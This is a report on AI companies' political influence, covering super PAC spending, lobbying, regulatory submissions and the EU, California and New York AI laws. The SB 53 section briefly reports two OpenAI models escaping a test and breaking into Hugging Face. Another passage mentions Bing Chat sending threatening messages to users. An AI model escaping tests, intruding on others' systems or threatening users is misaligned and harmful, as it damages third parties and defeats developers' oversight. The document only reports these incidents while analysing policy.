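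Much of the movement from government to industry in AI policy concerns electricity for data centers. Tanglis and O'Grady name three former members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the wholesale power market. Richard Glick, a former chairman, runs a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition in talks over the rules of a power market covering all or part of 13 states. These talks don't appear in lobbying reports. Allison Clements became a partner at a firm that promotes data centers, and Neil Chatterjee, another former chairman, advises a company that makes tools for electric utilities. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves chair a newer trade group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google.

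Some executives have taken a role in government without leaving their companies. Issue One reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sit on the White House's council of advisers on AI. It also says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. Issue One, which campaigns against the political power of technology companies, attributes the intervention to access bought with money. The council seats make this more plausible, but an administration that already favored the industry might have appointed the executives and intervened over the hearing without any lobbying.

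It is also hard to tell whether a company hires a former official for her knowledge or for her access to former colleagues. A former energy regulator knows how to get a power plant connected to the grid, which is valuable even without that access. One way to separate the two is to check whether a lobbyist's income falls when the legislator she used to work for leaves office, since she would lose that access but keep her knowledge.

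### Who pays for the AI super PACs

Leading the Future, one of the two networks that dominated AI election spending in 2026, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. It has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation rather than candidates. *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (Axios, 2025) described the offshoot's main aim as federal rules in place of state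 ones.

Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections. This includes a $20 million donation that Reuters reported in July 2026. These details come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis of federal election records. The condition keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaigns, but it may do less to limit the network's total campaign spending, because a group that receives $20 million for policy work can ask its other donors to pay for elections.

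Anthropic may support regulation out of real concern, but strict rules could also hurt its rivals more than they hurt Anthropic, and they would suit its marketing as the careful company. Motives may be just as mixed on OpenAI's side. Brockman's donations are personal, and he may believe that fifty sets of state rules would slow useful technology, but he also owns part of OpenAI, which would have to follow those rules.

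Meta has its own committees for state elections. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* reports that Meta and Alphabet have funded super PACs in Texas and California that target rules on where companies can build data centers and how openly they must describe their algorithms. Gadget Review is a consumer technology site, so it is a weaker source than an election filing. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) also describes both sides of the regulation debate spending money on state races, so tallies of congressional spending understate total election spending.

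The strategy comes from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, raised a very large fund, spent tens of millions of dollars against candidates who wanted strict rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* also reports that former staff of the consulting firm Targeted Victory worked on both industries' campaigns. A fund like this can affect legislators it never targets if they believe it could target them.

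AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The super PACs spent much less than that on congressional races, because the money also pays for staff and issue advertising, and some of it remains unspent.

### The Bores race and the November results

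The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, sought the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. By Stan's figures, which total slightly more than the Intercept's $21.3 million, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In June he finished second to Micah Lasher.

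Leading the Future could count Bores's defeat as a win, even though the side backing him spent nearly twice as much. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. The attacks may be why Bores lost the nomination, or voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. Bores told the Intercept he thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

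American Mission had clearer successes in the Texas Republican primaries, where three of the candidates it supported won crowded contests. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $747,000 on one of them, Gober, nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. In a race with many little-known candidates, that much advertising could plausibly have affected the result. Many of the candidates that AI super PACs supported also had friendly language about AI on their campaign sites. Some probably held these views already. Others may have added the language in the hope of attracting money, in which case the super PACs would have influenced them before spending anything on their races.

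Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million in cash. Its general election spending eventually reached about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

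Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the network's largest spending on a competitive race, but she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that Leading the Future or Public First supported in the closest races also lost. Because the losers included candidates from both networks, the results seem to reflect a bad night for Republicans more than voters' judgment of one side's view of AI. Across the cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end.

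### Payments through Delaware companies

Super PACs must report their payments as well as their donors. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on money in politics, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission against American Mission and Think Big. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) alleges that the two committees paid for almost everything through shell companies to hide which businesses did the work. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that each committee had sent more than 90% of its spending to one of two Delaware corporations, over $10 million in total that year. Both corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses. By late October, the Intercept was reporting that Leading the Future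 had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies.

These allegations come from an opponent of the practice, and Leading the Future did not respond to the Intercept. If they are true, the public can still see who gave the money and which candidate it was meant to help, but not which advertising firms and consultants received it. Super PACs are not allowed to coordinate with candidates, but one could do so through a consultant who works for both. Reporters can't look for shared consultants if they can trace the payments only to a mail center.

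### What the money bought

A super PAC's record of wins is nearly useless as a measure of its influence. If it supports 20 candidates in safe seats and 19 win, it can advertise a 95% success rate, although all 19 might have won without it. Spending on safe seats can still be useful because it introduces the donor to people who will almost certainly be in Congress next year, and experiments have tested whether donors do get better access. Leading the Future's retreat to safe seats therefore has two possible explanations. It may have decided that its support would hurt candidates in close races, as several observers told Sledge, or it may have found a cheaper way to build relationships with members of Congress.

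For the industry, the most valuable effect of this spending would be deterring legislators who never faced an attack. A state senator who reads about the $8.1 million spent against Bores may quietly drop an AI bill, and no election filing would show it. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether legislators facing a primary introduced fewer AI bills after June 2026 than similar legislators who were safe or retiring. The evidence so far is rough, but it suggests that any deterrence was incomplete. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, according to an American Action Forum count cited by the Project On Government Oversight. However, many of these bills may be older than the Bores race, and introducing a bill is much less risky than fighting for it.

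The evidence of a backlash is better, but its target is unclear. On the day Graham lost, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. These voters may object to power bills, noise or job losses without knowing that AI super PACs exist. Andrews' nickname for Graham linked data centers to the super PACs, which suggests she thought doing so would win votes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

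The industry's main request is federal preemption of state AI laws, so votes on it in the new Congress will be the first real test of whether the spending changed anyone's mind. The super PACs tended to choose candidates who already agreed with them, so any difference between those candidates' votes and other members' votes would mostly reflect that choice. It would be much stronger evidence if members who had opposed preemption voted for it after a super PAC supported or threatened them.

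## What company submissions, testimony and interviews show

Lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not what it wanted done with them. In written submissions and testimony, a company has to state its position. These texts are public, so they contain only what the company was willing to defend openly.

### What companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025, the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a set of federal priorities. NITRD, a federal program for computing research, published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used Google's Gemini model to label the full set by type of sender and general outlook on AI. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from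 everybody else.

OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted federal law to preempt state AI laws, but companies disagreed about what the federal rules should be. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI and leave developers alone until concrete harms appear. Anthropic wanted the law to require developers to test their models for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. It also wanted export limits on some models' weights, while Meta, which gave its models' weights away, opposed limits on open weights. Google wanted foreign governments to avoid "regulatory checkpoints" on model development, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*.

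The quotations are more reliable than the labels. In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on the sender's outlook about 85% of the time. At that rate, they would disagree on about 1,400 of the 9,583 remaining comments. The paper's "civil society" group also includes private individuals, JPMorgan Chase and the US Chamber of Commerce, so it can't be used to represent public-interest groups. Carvão is a former IBM executive and a venture capital investor, as the paper discloses.

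People who answer government requests for comment do not represent the public. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared requests about AI in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied with how each government asked. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the answers and firms sent 24%.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the submissions with the finished Action Plan, using software that groups related words into topics. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development. It was less reflective of the concerns of individuals, who had written more about AI's effects on their lives.

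That agreement is weak evidence of influence. The administration had already said that the plan would sustain America's AI dominance and spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements, so it shared the companies' main aims before it read their submissions. Companies may have helped to form those aims earlier, but the submissions can't show that. The companies also seem to have tailored their submissions to the administration. Tech Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all framed their proposals as matters of national security, and that OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages.

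### Who gives regulators evidence

Companies might also influence regulators by supplying most of the facts. Scholars call it information capture when regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they provide. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it by counting the sources cited in comments to US agencies. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets, each a file on a proposed rule or a request for information, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, form letters and extra attachments. They used Gemini to extract the citations. In a test against comments they had marked by hand, at least 80% of its extractions were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of the real citations.

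Businesses cited sources less than any other kind of organization did. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave some of the legal citation to the associations that represent them.

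The average business in this study may not resemble Google or OpenAI, because the group includes any company that sent a comment of two pages or more. The study also counts some technical reports on company websites as websites rather than research. And a company can describe what it knows about its own products without citing anything. Even so, the results don't fit the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research, at least in public comments.

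More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. About 40% of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses, yet the paper's discussion describes businesses as the most frequent users of their own research. Businesses did stand out for their use of preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, which made up 64% of their self-citations.

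Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether the citations changed any rules, since many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule. An agency's reply to a comment is also weak evidence that the comment had influence. They describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. But other research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

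### What senators heard and repeated

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on "Oversight of AI", held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines into themes and found three ideas that company witnesses put forward and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance the nation's values by building it.

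Leach's best example is about the benefits of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's caveat.

Leach's example about inevitability is weaker. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken it from Dally's testimony.

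The paper also overstates the industry's share of the witnesses. The text lists ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the paper's witness list has 21 names, and only eight of them spoke for technology companies. Another five had past or present ties to the industry, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and did not speak for it. Leach, who worked alone, did not count how often senators rejected the three ideas, so the quotations can't show how widely senators accepted them.

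### Contacts that leave no public text

Because private meetings and dinners produce no transcript, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States and Europe. The interviewees saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy. Two members of the research team coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled any disagreements.

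| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials toward certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Press their case at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers whose work reaches officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release only what helps them | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of their executives and engineers | 7 |
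| Media capture | Influence news coverage that reaches officials | 7 |

A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than their critics. The staffer also said that companies often support academics who already agree with them rather than paying anyone to change their mind.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hurt competitors, which the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. One of them thought AI developers had no such goal because they had not yet turned their technology into a successful business. That reason no longer holds for OpenAI or Anthropic.

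Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The researchers contacted nobody working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so companies had no chance to give their own account. Because the interviewees chose from a list, the counts show which channels experts considered important but don't measure how well any of them works.

Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. If those reports are right, a study of public submissions will make these companies look more willing to accept rules than they are. Official registers don't solve this problem. One interviewee said industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, but that count doesn't show what anyone said.

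News reports can reveal some private contacts. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, 2026) coded news articles about global AI events and identified 27 patterns of capture, including officials later going to work for AI companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The articles cover only cases that reporters found and considered newsworthy, so they can't show how common each pattern is.

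### Whether calls for evidence serve delay

Some companies and politicians ask governments to wait for better evidence of harm before they regulate AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence but argue that too high a standard delays useful rules. Their argument has five steps:

1. Much of the evidence about AI's risks comes from the companies that build it and from researchers with ties to them.
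2. This evidence is incomplete, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure or have never happened before.
3. A government that insists on strong evidence before acting will therefore neglect some real risks.
4. Delay benefits companies that face regulation, and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar demands to obtain it.
5. Governments should therefore start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to disclose information.

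In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sent threatening messages to some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure.

Casper and colleagues also criticize an article by 17 researchers that called for evidence-based AI policy. The article did not disclose that five of the researchers had company ties. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies. The article should have told readers about these ties, but they don't make its argument wrong, and the criticism doesn't apply to the other 12 researchers.

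The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it seems. Casper and colleagues place a 2024 letter from members of Congress about an AI bill beside 1965 testimony that urged caution about acting against tobacco. The wording is similar, but people who oppose a rule that really is unjustified will also say that it lacks evidence. By 1965, doctors already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, while the evidence for the mass-casualty AI risks discussed in the letter was mostly forecasts and laboratory tests.

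Whether it is wise to delay a rule depends on the risk and the cost of the rule. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent $10 billion of harm a year if a suspected danger is real. With a 20% chance that the danger is real, each year of waiting costs society $1 billion on average. With a 5% chance, each year of waiting saves $500 million on average.

Rules that produce evidence are easier to justify than stricter rules because they often cost less, and they show whether stricter rules are needed. They also offer a rough test of a company's motives. A company that sincerely wants better evidence should usually accept a duty to report serious accidents. If it asks for evidence but opposes such duties, it is more likely to be trying to delay regulation, though it may also be protecting trade secrets.

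### Whether safety language weakens oversight

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work to prevent binding rules. They begin with voluntary policies in which a company promises extra protections if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. These policies depend on good tests, so companies describe their tests as rigorous. But when governments consider binding rules, companies describe the same science as immature. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in a 2023 comment to the US government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, writing about California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, called the science's immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

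Governments and universities then help develop the science, often with the companies' cooperation or money. Their involvement makes the voluntary policies look more trustworthy, and Yew and Judge conclude that this reduces the pressure for law. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, had warned that safety language could give harmful AI "a veneer of safety". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* complains that the US government let industry expertise lead its safety work, while much of the industry fought even SB 1047's narrow requirements.

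Yew and Judge accept that the safety methods may still protect people. Companies also don't necessarily contradict themselves when they call a test both rigorous and immature. A test may be good enough for a company to decide when to add safeguards, but too unsettled to write into a law that is hard to change. That is a reason for a flexible law rather than no law. Such a law could, for example, require companies to test and publish the results but let the methods improve.

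The 2025 submissions give the argument little support. Carvão and colleagues found that companies rarely advocated for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception. Companies that opposed regulation mostly cited competition with China and the burden of differing state laws. Anthropic used safety language to ask for mandatory tests, but only once there was evidence of critical risks, a condition that could itself cause delay.

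Companies also know things that regulators don't. Wei and colleagues quote the former congressional staffer on a hearing where experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer. Without those experts, Congress would have missed the helpful information. But the same gap in knowledge makes it harder for officials to notice what a company has left out. Dickinson lists this gap among the conditions that make technology industries prone to regulatory capture.

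A claim that benefits a company can still be true. For example, Meta may gain from looser rules on open models, and those models may also help outside researchers find flaws. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society. Officials with their own testers could check many company claims directly instead of guessing at motives.

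## How company positions compare with the AI laws that passed or failed

Successive drafts of a law can show whether its wording moved toward what a company had asked for, but rarely why, because a governor, a rival company or a group of academics may have wanted the same change.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The Commission planned to regulate AI according to how it is used, with the strictest requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It proposed no requirements for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Member states added some requirements for these developers in 2022, and the European Parliament wanted stricter ones in 2023.

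Google and Microsoft argued that the duties should fall on whoever uses a model for a high-risk purpose. OpenAI made a similar case in a 2022 paper for EU officials, which *Time* magazine later obtained. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply, then took the remark back within days.

France, Germany and Italy pushed in the same direction in November 2023, when they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these developers. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

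They lost the main point, because the final Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Codes survived only as a way for developers to show that they meet these duties. The EU presumes that the additional duties apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The American state laws start at 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations faces the EU's strictest duties but isn't covered by the state laws.

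Independent experts drafted the code of practice for these models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went far beyond the Act.

That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law that would postpone the rules for high-risk uses. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move most of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The companies did not get a delay in the duties for general-purpose models, which kept their original start date of August 2025.

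### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An early version analyzed by the Senate Judiciary Committee would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications. By July, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they would not cause a catastrophe, and it would have let the state sue for large penalties before any harm occurred.

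Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee in July that it did not support this text. It wanted each developer to publish a safety plan but decide its contents for itself. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", and a developer with a poor plan could share the liability. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the new division and several reporting and whistleblower rules.

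The August version fell about halfway between the earlier bill and Anthropic's requests. Legislators removed the division, sharply narrowed enforcement before harm occurs and adopted language about "reasonable care". But they moved some of the division's powers to another agency and ignored several of Anthropic's smaller requests. The bill had also become stricter in one respect, with outside audits from 2028 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain and still had concerns about the audits.

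OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Wiener replied to OpenAI that he was asking large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Venture investors, some academics and some Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

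The legislature passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Industry groups had made the same argument. It was an odd reason to reject the bill, because one that also covered smaller models would have burdened far more companies, and these groups would probably have fought it harder.

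### SB 53, the narrower law that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had co-founded an AI company. The group's June 2025 report still recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on parts of the report.

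On September 5, 2025, days before the final votes, legislators cut the bill back "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited the strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, up from $100 million. The state attorney general lost the power to change which companies the law covers, and the Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature.

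The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Even after the cuts, these three groups objected to the exemption for smaller developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a risky model. Their objection was reasonable, and the governor's experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size. But large firms that want to raise their rivals' costs would also oppose the exemption, and in this case legislators kept it.

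*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, asked California to treat a developer as compliant once it signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had just announced that the company would sign the code, and it already had a federal agreement, so the change could have freed OpenAI from new state duties. The final text gives OpenAI much less than it requested. A state office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute only if it is at least as strict as the state requirement, and the EU code does not qualify.

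SB 53 resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024 more closely than SB 1047 ever did.

| Subject | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Anthropic's request that month | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet state standards | Developer chooses the contents | Developer chooses the contents, then must publish and follow them |
| New agency | Frontier Model Division | None | None |
| Deadline to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
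| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only | Employees who work on serious risks |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Remove | None |
| Liability after a catastrophe | State could also sue before harm | Shared liability if a poor safety plan contributed | No special liability rule |

The match doesn't prove that Anthropic caused these changes. For example, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower rules in the September cuts, which the committee attributed to the bill's opponents. Anthropic also didn't get the new liability it had proposed for developers, including itself. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that safety and liability provisions had been traded away.

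The two bills also carry very different penalties. Under SB 1047, a first offense that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model that needed $1 billion of computing, that is $100 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, though a developer can be fined just for failing to publish a required document. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as good for innovation as well as safety.

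### Why Anthropic supported SB 53

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the cuts. In October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state rules that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but Fortune (2025) noted that his investment firm held a stake in the company.

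The claim about start-ups is hard to reconcile with SB 53. The law's main duties do not apply to a developer with $400 million in revenue, and none of its duties apply to a developer that has never trained a frontier model. Anthropic also did not lead the campaign for the bill. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and labor groups supported it too.

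A more plausible case for self-interest is that the bill could give Anthropic an advantage over its large rivals. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Such requirements cost Anthropic little but cost more for any large competitor that publishes less about safety. They also protect Anthropic's reputation for care from rivals that could otherwise make similar promises and break them.

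But a company that sincerely worried about a race would want the same rule. Anthropic argued that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. In that situation, each company might prefer to disclose more if the others had to as well. Because both self-interest and sincere concern would lead a company to support SB 53, the endorsement isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

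Anthropic's other positions offer limited evidence of whether it was sincere or protecting itself. Its 2024 proposal to make developers share liability for catastrophes could have cost it a great deal, which is some evidence of sincerity. But it also opposed most enforcement before harm occurs and asked for more time to report incidents, as a company protecting itself would. In 2024 it also proposed that a state agency could only raise the cost and computing threshold, which would mean covering fewer models. When it later endorsed SB 53, it said regulators should be able to update the rules as AI develops.

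The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that a licensing agency would keep models waiting for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Kahn mostly sides with Amodei, and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant doesn't need billions of dollars of computing before it opens, so AI could have few competitors under almost any rules.

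### OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53

OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. In July 2026, the company accepted published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as a common standard for the states (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). It warned that going beyond these risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. Later that month, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

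In a LinkedIn post on August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that might breach another organization's security and expose its private data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

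SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. The September 2025 cuts to the bill limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI was therefore asking California to fill a gap that concessions to the bill's opponents may have helped create.

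Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company. Kimura warned that the cost of monitoring could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer companies, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. The cost would give OpenAI little advantage as long as SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties, but more if California later extended the monitoring rule to them. OpenAI had another reason to ask for regulation, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to reassure investors after the break-in.

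OpenAI's description of its past also needs correcting. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a post OpenAI published on September 9, lists SB 53 among the laws the company "has supported", without mentioning that its support came after the bill was signed. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, called a similar line in the August post "a little funny", though he welcomed the request itself. In the September post, OpenAI also supported four other California bills, on risk assessors, AI auditors, children's chatbots and gene synthesis, and did admit that it had not previously endorsed some of them.

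By then the legislature had finished passing bills for the year. OpenAI still argued that companies should have to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Its position on state laws had softened since July. Lehane now wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", gave them 72 hours to report serious incidents and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

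Jack Clark wrote that month that Anthropic had not taken a position on the bill, but that the bill's definitions were too broad and its fines could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training. The AI Alliance, whose members include several universities as well as Meta and IBM, advertised against the bill, so the dispute was not simply between industry and academic critics.

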